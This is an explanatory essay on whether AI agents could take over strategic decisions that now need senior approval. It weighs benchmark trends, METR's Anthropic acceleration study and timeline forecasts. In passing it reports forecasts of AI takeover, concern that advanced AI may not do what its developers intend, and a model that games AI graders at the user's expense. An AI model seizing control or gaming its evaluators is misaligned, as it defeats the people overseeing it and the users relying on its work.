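# Will AI agents become capable enough to make strategic decisions that now need senior approval?

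## What counts as a strategic decision, and why it needs approval

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and takes a series of actions to reach a goal, using ordinary software such as a web browser, a database, an email account or a company's accounts. A chatbot can explain what to do about an overdue bill, while an agent can find the bill in the accounts, write to the supplier and prepare the payment. Organisations now give agents a good deal of work like this, above all in software engineering. They mostly leave the choices that set an organisation's course to senior people, such as which products to sell and how to spend next year's money. Whether agents could make those choices too depends on how capable the agents are, what makes the choices hard, and what a senior person's approval adds.

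Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one loosely, as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 widely used products, is stricter. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal by splitting it into steps, change something outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions. These requirements were still fairly easy to meet. For example, making three tool calls without help was enough to satisfy the one about goals. At the required level of independence, which the index describes in wording from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the agent still relies on a person for "critical determinations".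 A product can therefore easily count as an agent without ever having made an important decision.

### An invoice and a product line

Management scholars have argued for decades about which decisions are strategic. In 1976 Henry Mintzberg and two co-authors defined a decision as a specific commitment to action, usually of resources, and said that "strategic" simply meant important (abstract reposted by Value Investing World, 2007). John-Mariadoss (2023), in the textbook section *Defining Strategic Decisions*, objects that importance is subjective unless someone defines it, and turns to later writers who tried. One of them, Eric Van den Steen, observed in 2017 that commitment and irreversibility were the only features anyone had explicitly tied to strategic decisions. Others stress that a strategic decision is closely connected to the firm's other choices, its rivals' choices and what the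 firm can do later.

A strategic decision commits large resources, is hard to reverse, takes a long time to show results, and has no right answer that everyone accepts. These four properties are more useful than "importance" for judging agents because an outsider can check them.

A hypothetical company sells £200 million of kitchen appliances a year. Its bread machines bring in £14 million of that, and that amount is falling. Someone proposes closing the line and moving its £3 million annual budget to coffee grinders. In the same week, the company receives an £18,000 invoice from its cardboard box supplier.

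The sums differ, and the £3 million understates the gap, because the closure also commits jobs, factory space and the company's standing with retailers. The difference in reversibility matters at least as much. In a shareholder letter that the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, called decisions that are consequential and close to irreversible "one-way doors". Most others are two-way doors, and a light-weight process is enough for those, according to Amazon's next letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?* If the company overpays for boxes, it can ask for a refund or deduct the sum from its next order. Once it has sold the bread-machine tooling and a rival has taken the shelf space, it can reverse the closure only by starting again from nearly nothing.

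Strategic decisions also take longer to judge. A wrong payment tends to surface within weeks, when the accounts fail to balance or the supplier calls. It might take three years to learn whether closing the product line was wise, and even then nobody will know how many bread machines the company would have sold had it kept going. A clerk can check an invoice against the purchase order and the delivery note, but no such document exists for the product line. The finance director may want the better margin on grinders while the head of sales believes that bread machines are what get the company into the shops at all, and both could have sensible reasons. Mintzberg's paper also calls this kind of decision "unstructured", meaning that the organisation has no ready set of responses to it.

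The four properties come in degrees, and a decision can have some without the others. A payment to a fraudster is small, quickly discovered and sometimes impossible to recover. Still, most of what agents do at present resembles the invoice example. Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers' traffic and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible; 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and it looked at each one separately, so it would have missed a series of harmless-looking steps that together had a permanent effect. The data also end in early 2026. Even so, the true share could be well above 0.8% and most actions would still be reversible.

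### Who has to say yes

Senior approval is the rule that a named person with authority must consent before anyone, or anything, takes an action. Firms usually write the rule down in a delegation-of-authority schedule, a table that matches each kind of commitment with the rank of the person who can agree to it. The appliance company's schedule might look like this:

| Commitment | Who must consent | Example |
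|---|---|---|
| Up to £25,000 | Department manager | The order for cardboard boxes |
| Over £25,000, up to £1 million | Finance director | A new packing machine |
| Over £1 million, or closing any line with more than 5% of sales | Chief executive and board | Closing the bread-machine line |

Real schedules are messier but follow the same pattern. In *Talking Shop* (2023), a member of NeuGroup, a network for corporate finance staff, described a firm where managers in the planning team approve anything below $25,000, the chief financial officer becomes involved above $1 million and the chief executive at $10 million. At another firm, top executives can approve up to $25 million, and the board decides above that. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Approval Authority Schedule Policy* (2009) lets a manager approve up to $25,000 of ordinary goods but only $5,000 of consulting, where it is presumably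 harder to tell what the money bought.

So a decision can need board approval for reasons other than its cost. The closure clause in the invented schedule copies one in Moonpig Group's *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026). The online greeting-card company's board must decide on any commitment above £12 million, and also on ceasing any activity that brings in more than 5% of turnover, however little cash the closure needs. The flooring distributor Headlam, in its *Matters reserved for the board*, and the wallpaper and fabric maker Sanderson Design Group, in a 2026 document of the same name, similarly reserve for their boards any decision to stop a material part of the business. Moonpig Group's board sets the limits within which executives may act, and only the board can amend the schedule. At a company with rules like these, the board would have to decide whether to give an agent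 the power to close product lines.

The invoice, by contrast, arrives weeks after somebody with authority decided to buy the boxes. One NeuGroup member explained that once the right people have approved an invoice, an automatic payment needs just one more signature, from the treasury team, to confirm that the cash is there. An agent that pays invoices mostly carries out choices that people have already made.

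The person at the top of the schedule contributes partly by checking for errors. The chief executive may notice, for example, that the bread-machine forecast leaves out Christmas. Similarly, Toronto Metropolitan University doesn't let anyone approve their own expense claim, because people are bad at finding their own mistakes and unlikely to report their own fraud.

Approvers also know things the proposer doesn't. The chief executive might know that a large retailer is about to be sold, or that someone has quietly asked about buying the whole bread-machine division. A NeuGroup member made a milder version of this point, saying that the limits push divisional teams to consider what is best for the entire company.

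Departments also settle their differences during the approval process. The factory manager loses volume that helped pay for the building, the sales team loses a product it knows how to sell, and somebody has to handle the redundancies. If the chief executive won't sign until these people have resolved their disagreements, they have to argue before the company commits the money.

Finally, someone has to answer for the result. Chandra, who runs an AI company, argues in *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority* that an agent's authority needs an identifiable owner who approves what the agent may do, reviews how it performs and can take its access away.

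Better agents would reduce the need for some of these contributions more than others. An agent that makes fewer mistakes weakens the case for an error check. Giving it the company's files and meeting notes would supply some of the missing context, though perhaps not the quiet approach from a buyer, which nobody has written down. It is much less clear that a lower error rate would help departments agree or give the company someone to blame.

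Approval does not always deliver what it should. One NeuGroup member, whose chief executive approves everything above $2 million, warned that low limits can create a bottleneck at the top. Chandra points out that an employee with hundreds of requests to clear, little context and a productivity target has little chance to challenge any of them. That employee may approve requests without checking them at all, so a fair comparison would be between the agent and approval as people actually practise it.

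### Three questions in one

Whether agents will make strategic decisions depends on three questions: can an agent make them well, can anyone show that it can, and will anyone let it? People who disagree about the future of agents are often answering different ones.

Suppose an agent is better than the chief executive at deciding which product lines to close. The company closes perhaps one line a year, and each closure takes three years to judge. After five years it would have about three results, all affected by changes in the economy, and three good ones could reflect skill or luck. The accounts department may handle thousands of invoices a month, so it would know within the quarter whether it could trust an agent with them. Even if the agent were excellent at both jobs, the company would have good reason to believe so only for invoices.

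Permission is also a separate matter. Feng and colleagues argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that designers choose how independently an agent works, regardless of its capability, so a very capable agent may have to ask before every step while a limited one runs unattended on a simple job. They classify agents' autonomy by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs consent for something consequential. An observer can only read the log and press the off switch. In these terms, ending senior approval would turn the chief executive from an approver into an observer. A hurried company could also let an agent decide before anyone has checked that it decides well.

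### Four ways to measure an agent

Four terms come up constantly in arguments about whether agents are ready.

An agent's *error rate* is the share of tasks or decisions it gets wrong. The figure means little unless the reader knows the kind of task and the standard of success. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, working alone, failed at 21% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

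A *time horizon* is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run by itself. Long horizons are hard to measure. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. That November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

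*Reliability* describes how consistent, robust and predictable an agent is, and how limited its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and treats it as separate from an agent's average score. For example, two agents may each get 5% of invoices wrong, one only on those in foreign currencies and the other at random. A manager can plan around the first agent's errors but has to check everything the second does.

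*Calibration* is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. An approver could use these confidence levels to decide which proposals need a closer look.

All four measures need somebody to mark the agent's work right or wrong. That is easy with invoices, but for a decision like the one about the bread machines, the mark comes years later and people may dispute it. An agent could therefore have an excellent record on all four measures that includes no decisions of that kind. Late and disputed results also make strategic decisions harder for agents to learn. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America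 reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Opinions on how much this matters fall roughly into three groups. Some people think agents will be ready to make strategic decisions within a few years, because they have improved quickly and show little sign of stopping. Others think test results overstate what agents do at work, where instructions are vague and there is no answer key. A third group thinks people will keep approval whatever agents can do, because much of what an approver provides has little to do with skill. The disagreement comes down to four questions: how fast agents' error rates are falling, whether agents notice and fix their own mistakes, whether they choose well when results take a long time to appear, and whether organisations remove approval as agents improve.

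## The case that agents will be ready within a few years

People who expect agents to be ready soon usually rely on four claims. The first is that AI capability is growing exponentially. The second is that AI has started to speed up the research that produces better AI, so the growth may get faster still. The third is that judgement is a skill developers can train, as they trained coding. The fourth is that a firm that lets agents decide will move faster than one that waits for approval, so its rivals will have to do the same. If all four are true, agents will become good at strategic decisions within a few years, and companies will have a commercial reason to stop requiring approval. Forecasters have written much more about growth and research speed than about judgement and competition.

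The time horizon that METR measures now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Progress on other measures has sped up too. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best score on the group's combined index of benchmarks began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Around that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

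Longer time horizons might also matter more than they seem to. In a February 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed out that nobody can sensibly split a one-hour debugging job among several people, while teams routinely split up projects that last for months. Agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on big projects rely on a shared understanding of the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough might itself take two months. In the bread-machine example, agents could probably divide up the work of closing the line well before anyone had reason to trust them to decide whether to close it.

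One reason to think developers can train judgement is that agents are getting better at vague tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months (Tom's Hardware, *Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*). METR has also seen models improve on tasks that are hard to score. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. If he is right, an agent could become good at choosing which product line to close without having closed many before.

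The competition claim rests mostly on reasoning, though AI companies provide an example of the pressure. Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, since stopping alone would just change who leads. An appliance company whose competitors let agents choose their products could feel similar pressure. However, competition seems more likely to remove approval from small, frequent decisions first, because skipping approval for every invoice could save a full-time employee's worth of work, while skipping it for the rare strategic decision might save a company only a few weeks a year.

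### What the forecasters predict

Several prominent people and groups gave dates in the autumn of 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The Indian Express reported OpenAI's target in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of the founders of DeepMind, both gave estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Digg reported Legg's in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's in *"It's Soon"* (2026). Christiano gave his figures to Patel.

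| Forecaster | Prediction | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | "Likely" |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None; this is a target |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | End of 2027 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Two to three years from October 2026 | None reported |
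| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | November 2027 | About 1 in 3 |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | November 2027 | About 10% |

The AI Futures Project's figures and Christiano's one-in-three estimate depend on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Christiano, who stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, thinks the risk of a takeover is well above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Others give lower estimates based on the same evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and is hardly a sceptic, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

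Almost none of these forecasts is about who will make strategic decisions. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, as one good enough that an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AIs than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. Such a system would choose which experiments to run, and those choices can commit a lot of expensive computing power. But experiments often give results within days or weeks. To make a decision like the one about the bread machines, the system would have to apply the same skill to customers, staff and rivals, where decisions take years to judge. The same is true of a system that met OpenAI's target.

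Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Most people have never run an appliance company, so an agent at that level would have to improve much further before a board preferred it to the chief executive. Hassabis sets a higher bar, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. A system that passed might well have good business judgement too, though a theory in physics is much easier to check than a business decision.

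The AI Futures Project's forecast comes closest to covering strategic decisions. It gives a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which could automate all white-collar work, including running companies. Even then, companies would still need evidence that the AI makes strategic decisions well, and would have to decide whether to let it make them without senior approval.

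Christiano's takeover estimate is about AI seizing power, which is very different from a board giving it some. A company that believed him would have good reason to keep senior approval and perhaps require more of it. Lifland and colleagues also think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably do what its developers intend, and they want the industry to pause. So some of the people who expect very capable AI soonest would probably object most to letting it decide alone.

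### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project and Christiano both changed their estimates partly because of one study. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to long extracts in thezvi, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the METR staff did not get unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

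In its main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all the evidence, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was now about twice as fast, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but noted that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure.

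AI was still mostly helping people, though. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. But if research can go twice as fast with people in charge, a further speed-up wouldn't by itself show that agents were ready to take over.

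Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. Anthropic also reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now produce eight times as many lines of code as they used to, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

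Outsiders can't check most of METR's work, so they have to rely on its judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued, reasonably, that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

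METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Critics cited no evidence that this changed the result. They object that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

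Lorica points out that METR's public estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. But Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Since both estimates draw on Anthropic's data, the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

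### Whether spending explains the speed-up

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress is largely due to companies buying more chips, and that they can't keep increasing their purchases this quickly for more than a few years. If so, today's rapid progress could be temporary. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic used an unusual amount of computing power to train its Mythos model, whose scores jumped well above the earlier trend in spring 2026. However, the post's rough estimate of that computing power is about what the long-run trend would predict. The writer Ramez Naam is among those who have questioned the jump.

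METR replies that it is confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic tripled its training compute every year both before and after October 2025. The extra compute would have improved its models in both periods, but it couldn't explain why they improved twice as fast in the second.

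Compute could still drive much of the underlying progress, and the pace would probably drop if spending stopped growing. Companies also need compute to run experiments and the agents that help with research, so part of what METR credits to AI may depend on very heavy spending. The money doesn't seem about to run out. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. METR saw no major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. Spending therefore explains the past year's speed-up poorly, but it gives more reason to doubt that the speed-up will last into the 2030s.

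### How accurate the forecasters have been

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. That December, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI in the meantime. METR later found that AI was helping more than expected.

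The forecast dates then moved closer again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed the group's forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. Within three months, METR had published a result that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance. The group deserves some credit for revising its forecasts in public, but this history makes it hard to put much weight on any particular year.

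Cotra has described a similar surprise. In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The February estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), but of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. By November METR was measuring up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to her original guess, but METR used new and harder tasks, so the result doesn't settle which guess was better.

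Others also underestimated AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that AI might double the speed of companies' internal research around early 2028. Thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. As recently as September, Christiano had put the risk of losing control of AI within a year at 4%, Inc. Russia reported.

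Forecasters have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. More than a year later, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and Anthropic is presumably among the heaviest users of AI coding.

A year of forecasts that were too low is some reason to expect more surprises of the same kind. But people who have just been surprised can overcorrect. The November forecasts are also not independent of one another, so the fact that several moved together in the same fortnight is weaker evidence than it looks. Mother Jones notes that the forecasters belong to a small circle. Cotra works at METR, whose study moved Christiano's estimate, and she and Christiano are married.

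### Can developers train judgement?

The weakest of the four claims is that developers can train judgement like any other skill. The evidence for growth and for faster research comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and METR lists this among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Even Anthropic's least-specified tasks are coding tasks. In February Cotra thought AI was still worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity. In November much of the debate about timelines was still about "research taste", the ability to pick the experiments worth running.

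The competition claim also depends on agents having good judgement. A firm gains little by letting an agent close product lines quickly if the agent closes the wrong ones.

People who expect agents to be ready soon can reasonably reply that faster research could produce better ways to train judgement. Automated researchers might find a method that people have missed. But they would still need a way to tell good strategic decisions from bad ones without waiting years for each result.

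## The case that test results overstate what agents do at work

Some people doubt that AI agents are close to making strategic decisions, even though they accept that agents score well on tests. They argue that test tasks are neater than work in an office, so an agent that can finish a 20-hour test task may fail at a much shorter real job. If so, test scores make agents look ready before they are, especially for decisions with no accepted right answer.

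In May 2025, when the best models could complete test tasks that take people about an hour half the time, Epoch AI asked why AI had automated so little hour-long work. Most emails, for example, take less than an hour to write, and people were still writing them.

### What the tests leave out

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, describes five systematic differences between its test tasks and real ones. Nathan Witkin quotes all five in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of METR's method. The bread-machine decision differs from a test task in all five ways.

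| METR's test tasks | Closing the bread-machine line |
|---|---|
| Software can score every answer | The result takes years to appear, and people may dispute it |
| The agent has nobody to work with or compete against | Rivals and retailers respond to whatever the company does |
| Resources are rarely tight | Money spent on coffee grinders can't go to anything else |
| One mistake seldom ruins the task | The company would struggle to reopen the line |
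| Little changes unless the agent changes it | Prices and rivals' products keep changing during the analysis |

METR turned these differences into 16 "messiness factors" and used them to score every task that takes people at least a minute. No model then available succeeded on more than 30% of attempts at the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, since the messier tasks are more like real work. Todd replies that models were improving on messy tasks about as fast as on neat ones, which suggests that AI will learn to handle messy tasks too, but later. That is a good reply for the kinds of mess METR tested, but none of its tasks was as messy as original research, let alone running a company, so the trend might not hold there.

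Automatic scoring can miss flaws in an agent's work even in programming. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts an agent's work as correct if it passes tests written by the original programmers. Those tests don't check whether the documentation is good or whether a colleague could maintain the code. METR (2025) concluded that this kind of scoring may overestimate how well agents perform in practice. Similarly, an agent planning the closure of the bread-machine line could get the sums right but overlook the retailer that stocks the company's whole range because of the bread machines.

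Models may also have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. More than half of the tasks in METR's original set came from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of HCAST's tasks had public solutions. OpenAI found contamination and design flaws in SWE-bench Verified and urged developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

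Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human times used for comparison. METR had only about three successful human timings per task, mostly from engineers it found through its staff's professional networks. It also paid them by the hour, which he says rewarded slow work. But the pay included bonuses for speed, including one that went only to the fastest person on a task, so the incentive to work slowly was probably weak.

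Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. If the engineers had all taken three times too long, every time horizon would also be three times too long, but the horizons would still double just as often. Contamination is harder to dismiss, because it could raise scores on some tasks and not others. Looking at what happens when people give agents real work is a better way to settle the matter.

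### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of this kind. For its September report, it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The figures exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

The November report extended the data to October, with an updated method. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both are large improvements, but agents still failed most tasks in each group. They also improved more slowly than models did on SWE-Bench Pro, where scores started from almost the same level.

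These rates are for work that agents completed without help. The September report also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Someone who hears only that an agent "succeeded" at a day's work could easily miss that a researcher had corrected it partway through.

Success rates varied a lot by type of work. OpenAI gave three of the rates below in its summary, and the Russian technology site iXBT reported the other two in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

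| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Success rates vary similarly across broader categories. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, between August and October agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

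Three of the four lowest rates in these figures are for building software, which counts against the expectation that agents will be best at code because code is easy to test. One likely reason is that the code has to fit into a large system that other people keep changing, a feature METR's tasks mostly lacked. The tasks may also differ in length, since checking on a training run can take minutes.

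OpenAI's figures could be too high or too low. OpenAI left out tasks with no clear outcome, which probably removed some of the messiest work. An AI classifier may also rate the work too highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that are hard for people to correct. On the other hand, researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks or broken tools, and a person would have failed at those too.

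### Nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, uses this kind of data to estimate the longest task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. The estimate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google had published a chart like OpenAI's when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, though Google's covered only one period.

Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data imply, to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He describes no such adjustment for Google, so the two figures don't show that Google's agents are worse. He says the size of the adjustment makes little difference to his conclusions.

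Agents can succeed at nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks and still need tasks as short as 16 minutes to reach 80%, because their success rate rises slowly as tasks get shorter. In October, halving the length of a task from around six hours to around three raised the rate only from 35% to 46%. If each further halving helps about as much on the logistic curve that researchers usually fit to such data, the rate reaches 80% at around 16 or 17 minutes. This is a rough estimate from two points, without Naam's adjustment, but it suggests that his answer is about right.

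Naam then compared his results with forecasts based on test scores. He used a rule of thumb that a model's 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. This gave estimates of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times his results. He also found that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by more than 100 times.

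The rule of thumb is a weak point because it extends METR's results to models METR may not have tested, but the gap is wide even without it. METR's chart showed Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% time horizon of four hours in early 2026, 15 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents could do 80% of the time in the autumn.

Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for much office work. A company would soon stop using an agent that paid one in five invoices incorrectly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI forecasts, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. The trend at 50% therefore may not hold at the success rates many businesses would need.

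### When people grade the work

People can also check test scores by judging whether a model's work is good enough to use. Epoch AI did this with six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and Kelly Hong reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

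A top index score therefore didn't mean that a model could match an Epoch employee. Thezvi reported that users found GPT-6.2 Astra extremely intelligent but poor at working out what they wanted, which fits this result.

Epoch is one small research organisation, and another employer might have lower standards or simpler work. But other studies with demanding graders have also found low success rates. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare their work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. When the index was first released, the best result was 2.5%.

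Another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, imitates office projects that last for weeks and requires the agent to find what it needs in thousands of emails, Slack messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported in June that the best model met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, though plenty of useful human work would fail that standard too. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would find only by combining several sources. For anyone who approves an agent's proposals, this change in the type of mistake is more worrying than the low score, because a chief executive who skims a proposal would probably miss the same details.

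Agents have also struggled with open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which a Princeton-led team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents soon dropped them because of poor or made-up data. The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' versions, so it can't show how often agents would fail. It does give an example of an agent having a good idea and failing to recognise it.

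### How much of the gap is real

People who trust the test scores more have a good explanation for part of the gap. METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in that field might finish up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers know their systems well, so a repair that takes one of them 16 minutes could take METR's testers more than two and a half hours. METR and OpenAI could therefore be describing the same level of ability, even though their task times differ.

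Naam accepts this point but says it isn't enough. Even if every insider were ten times faster, agents would still fall short of the forecasts by a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google.

The insiders' speed explains the gap better at a 50% success rate. METR's longest time horizon for a public model is about 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeed at slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Speed alone could account for that roughly tenfold difference. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about how often agents succeed at short, ordinary jobs. Test designers screen out vague instructions and missing files, but at work these can ruin a ten-minute task as easily as a ten-hour one.

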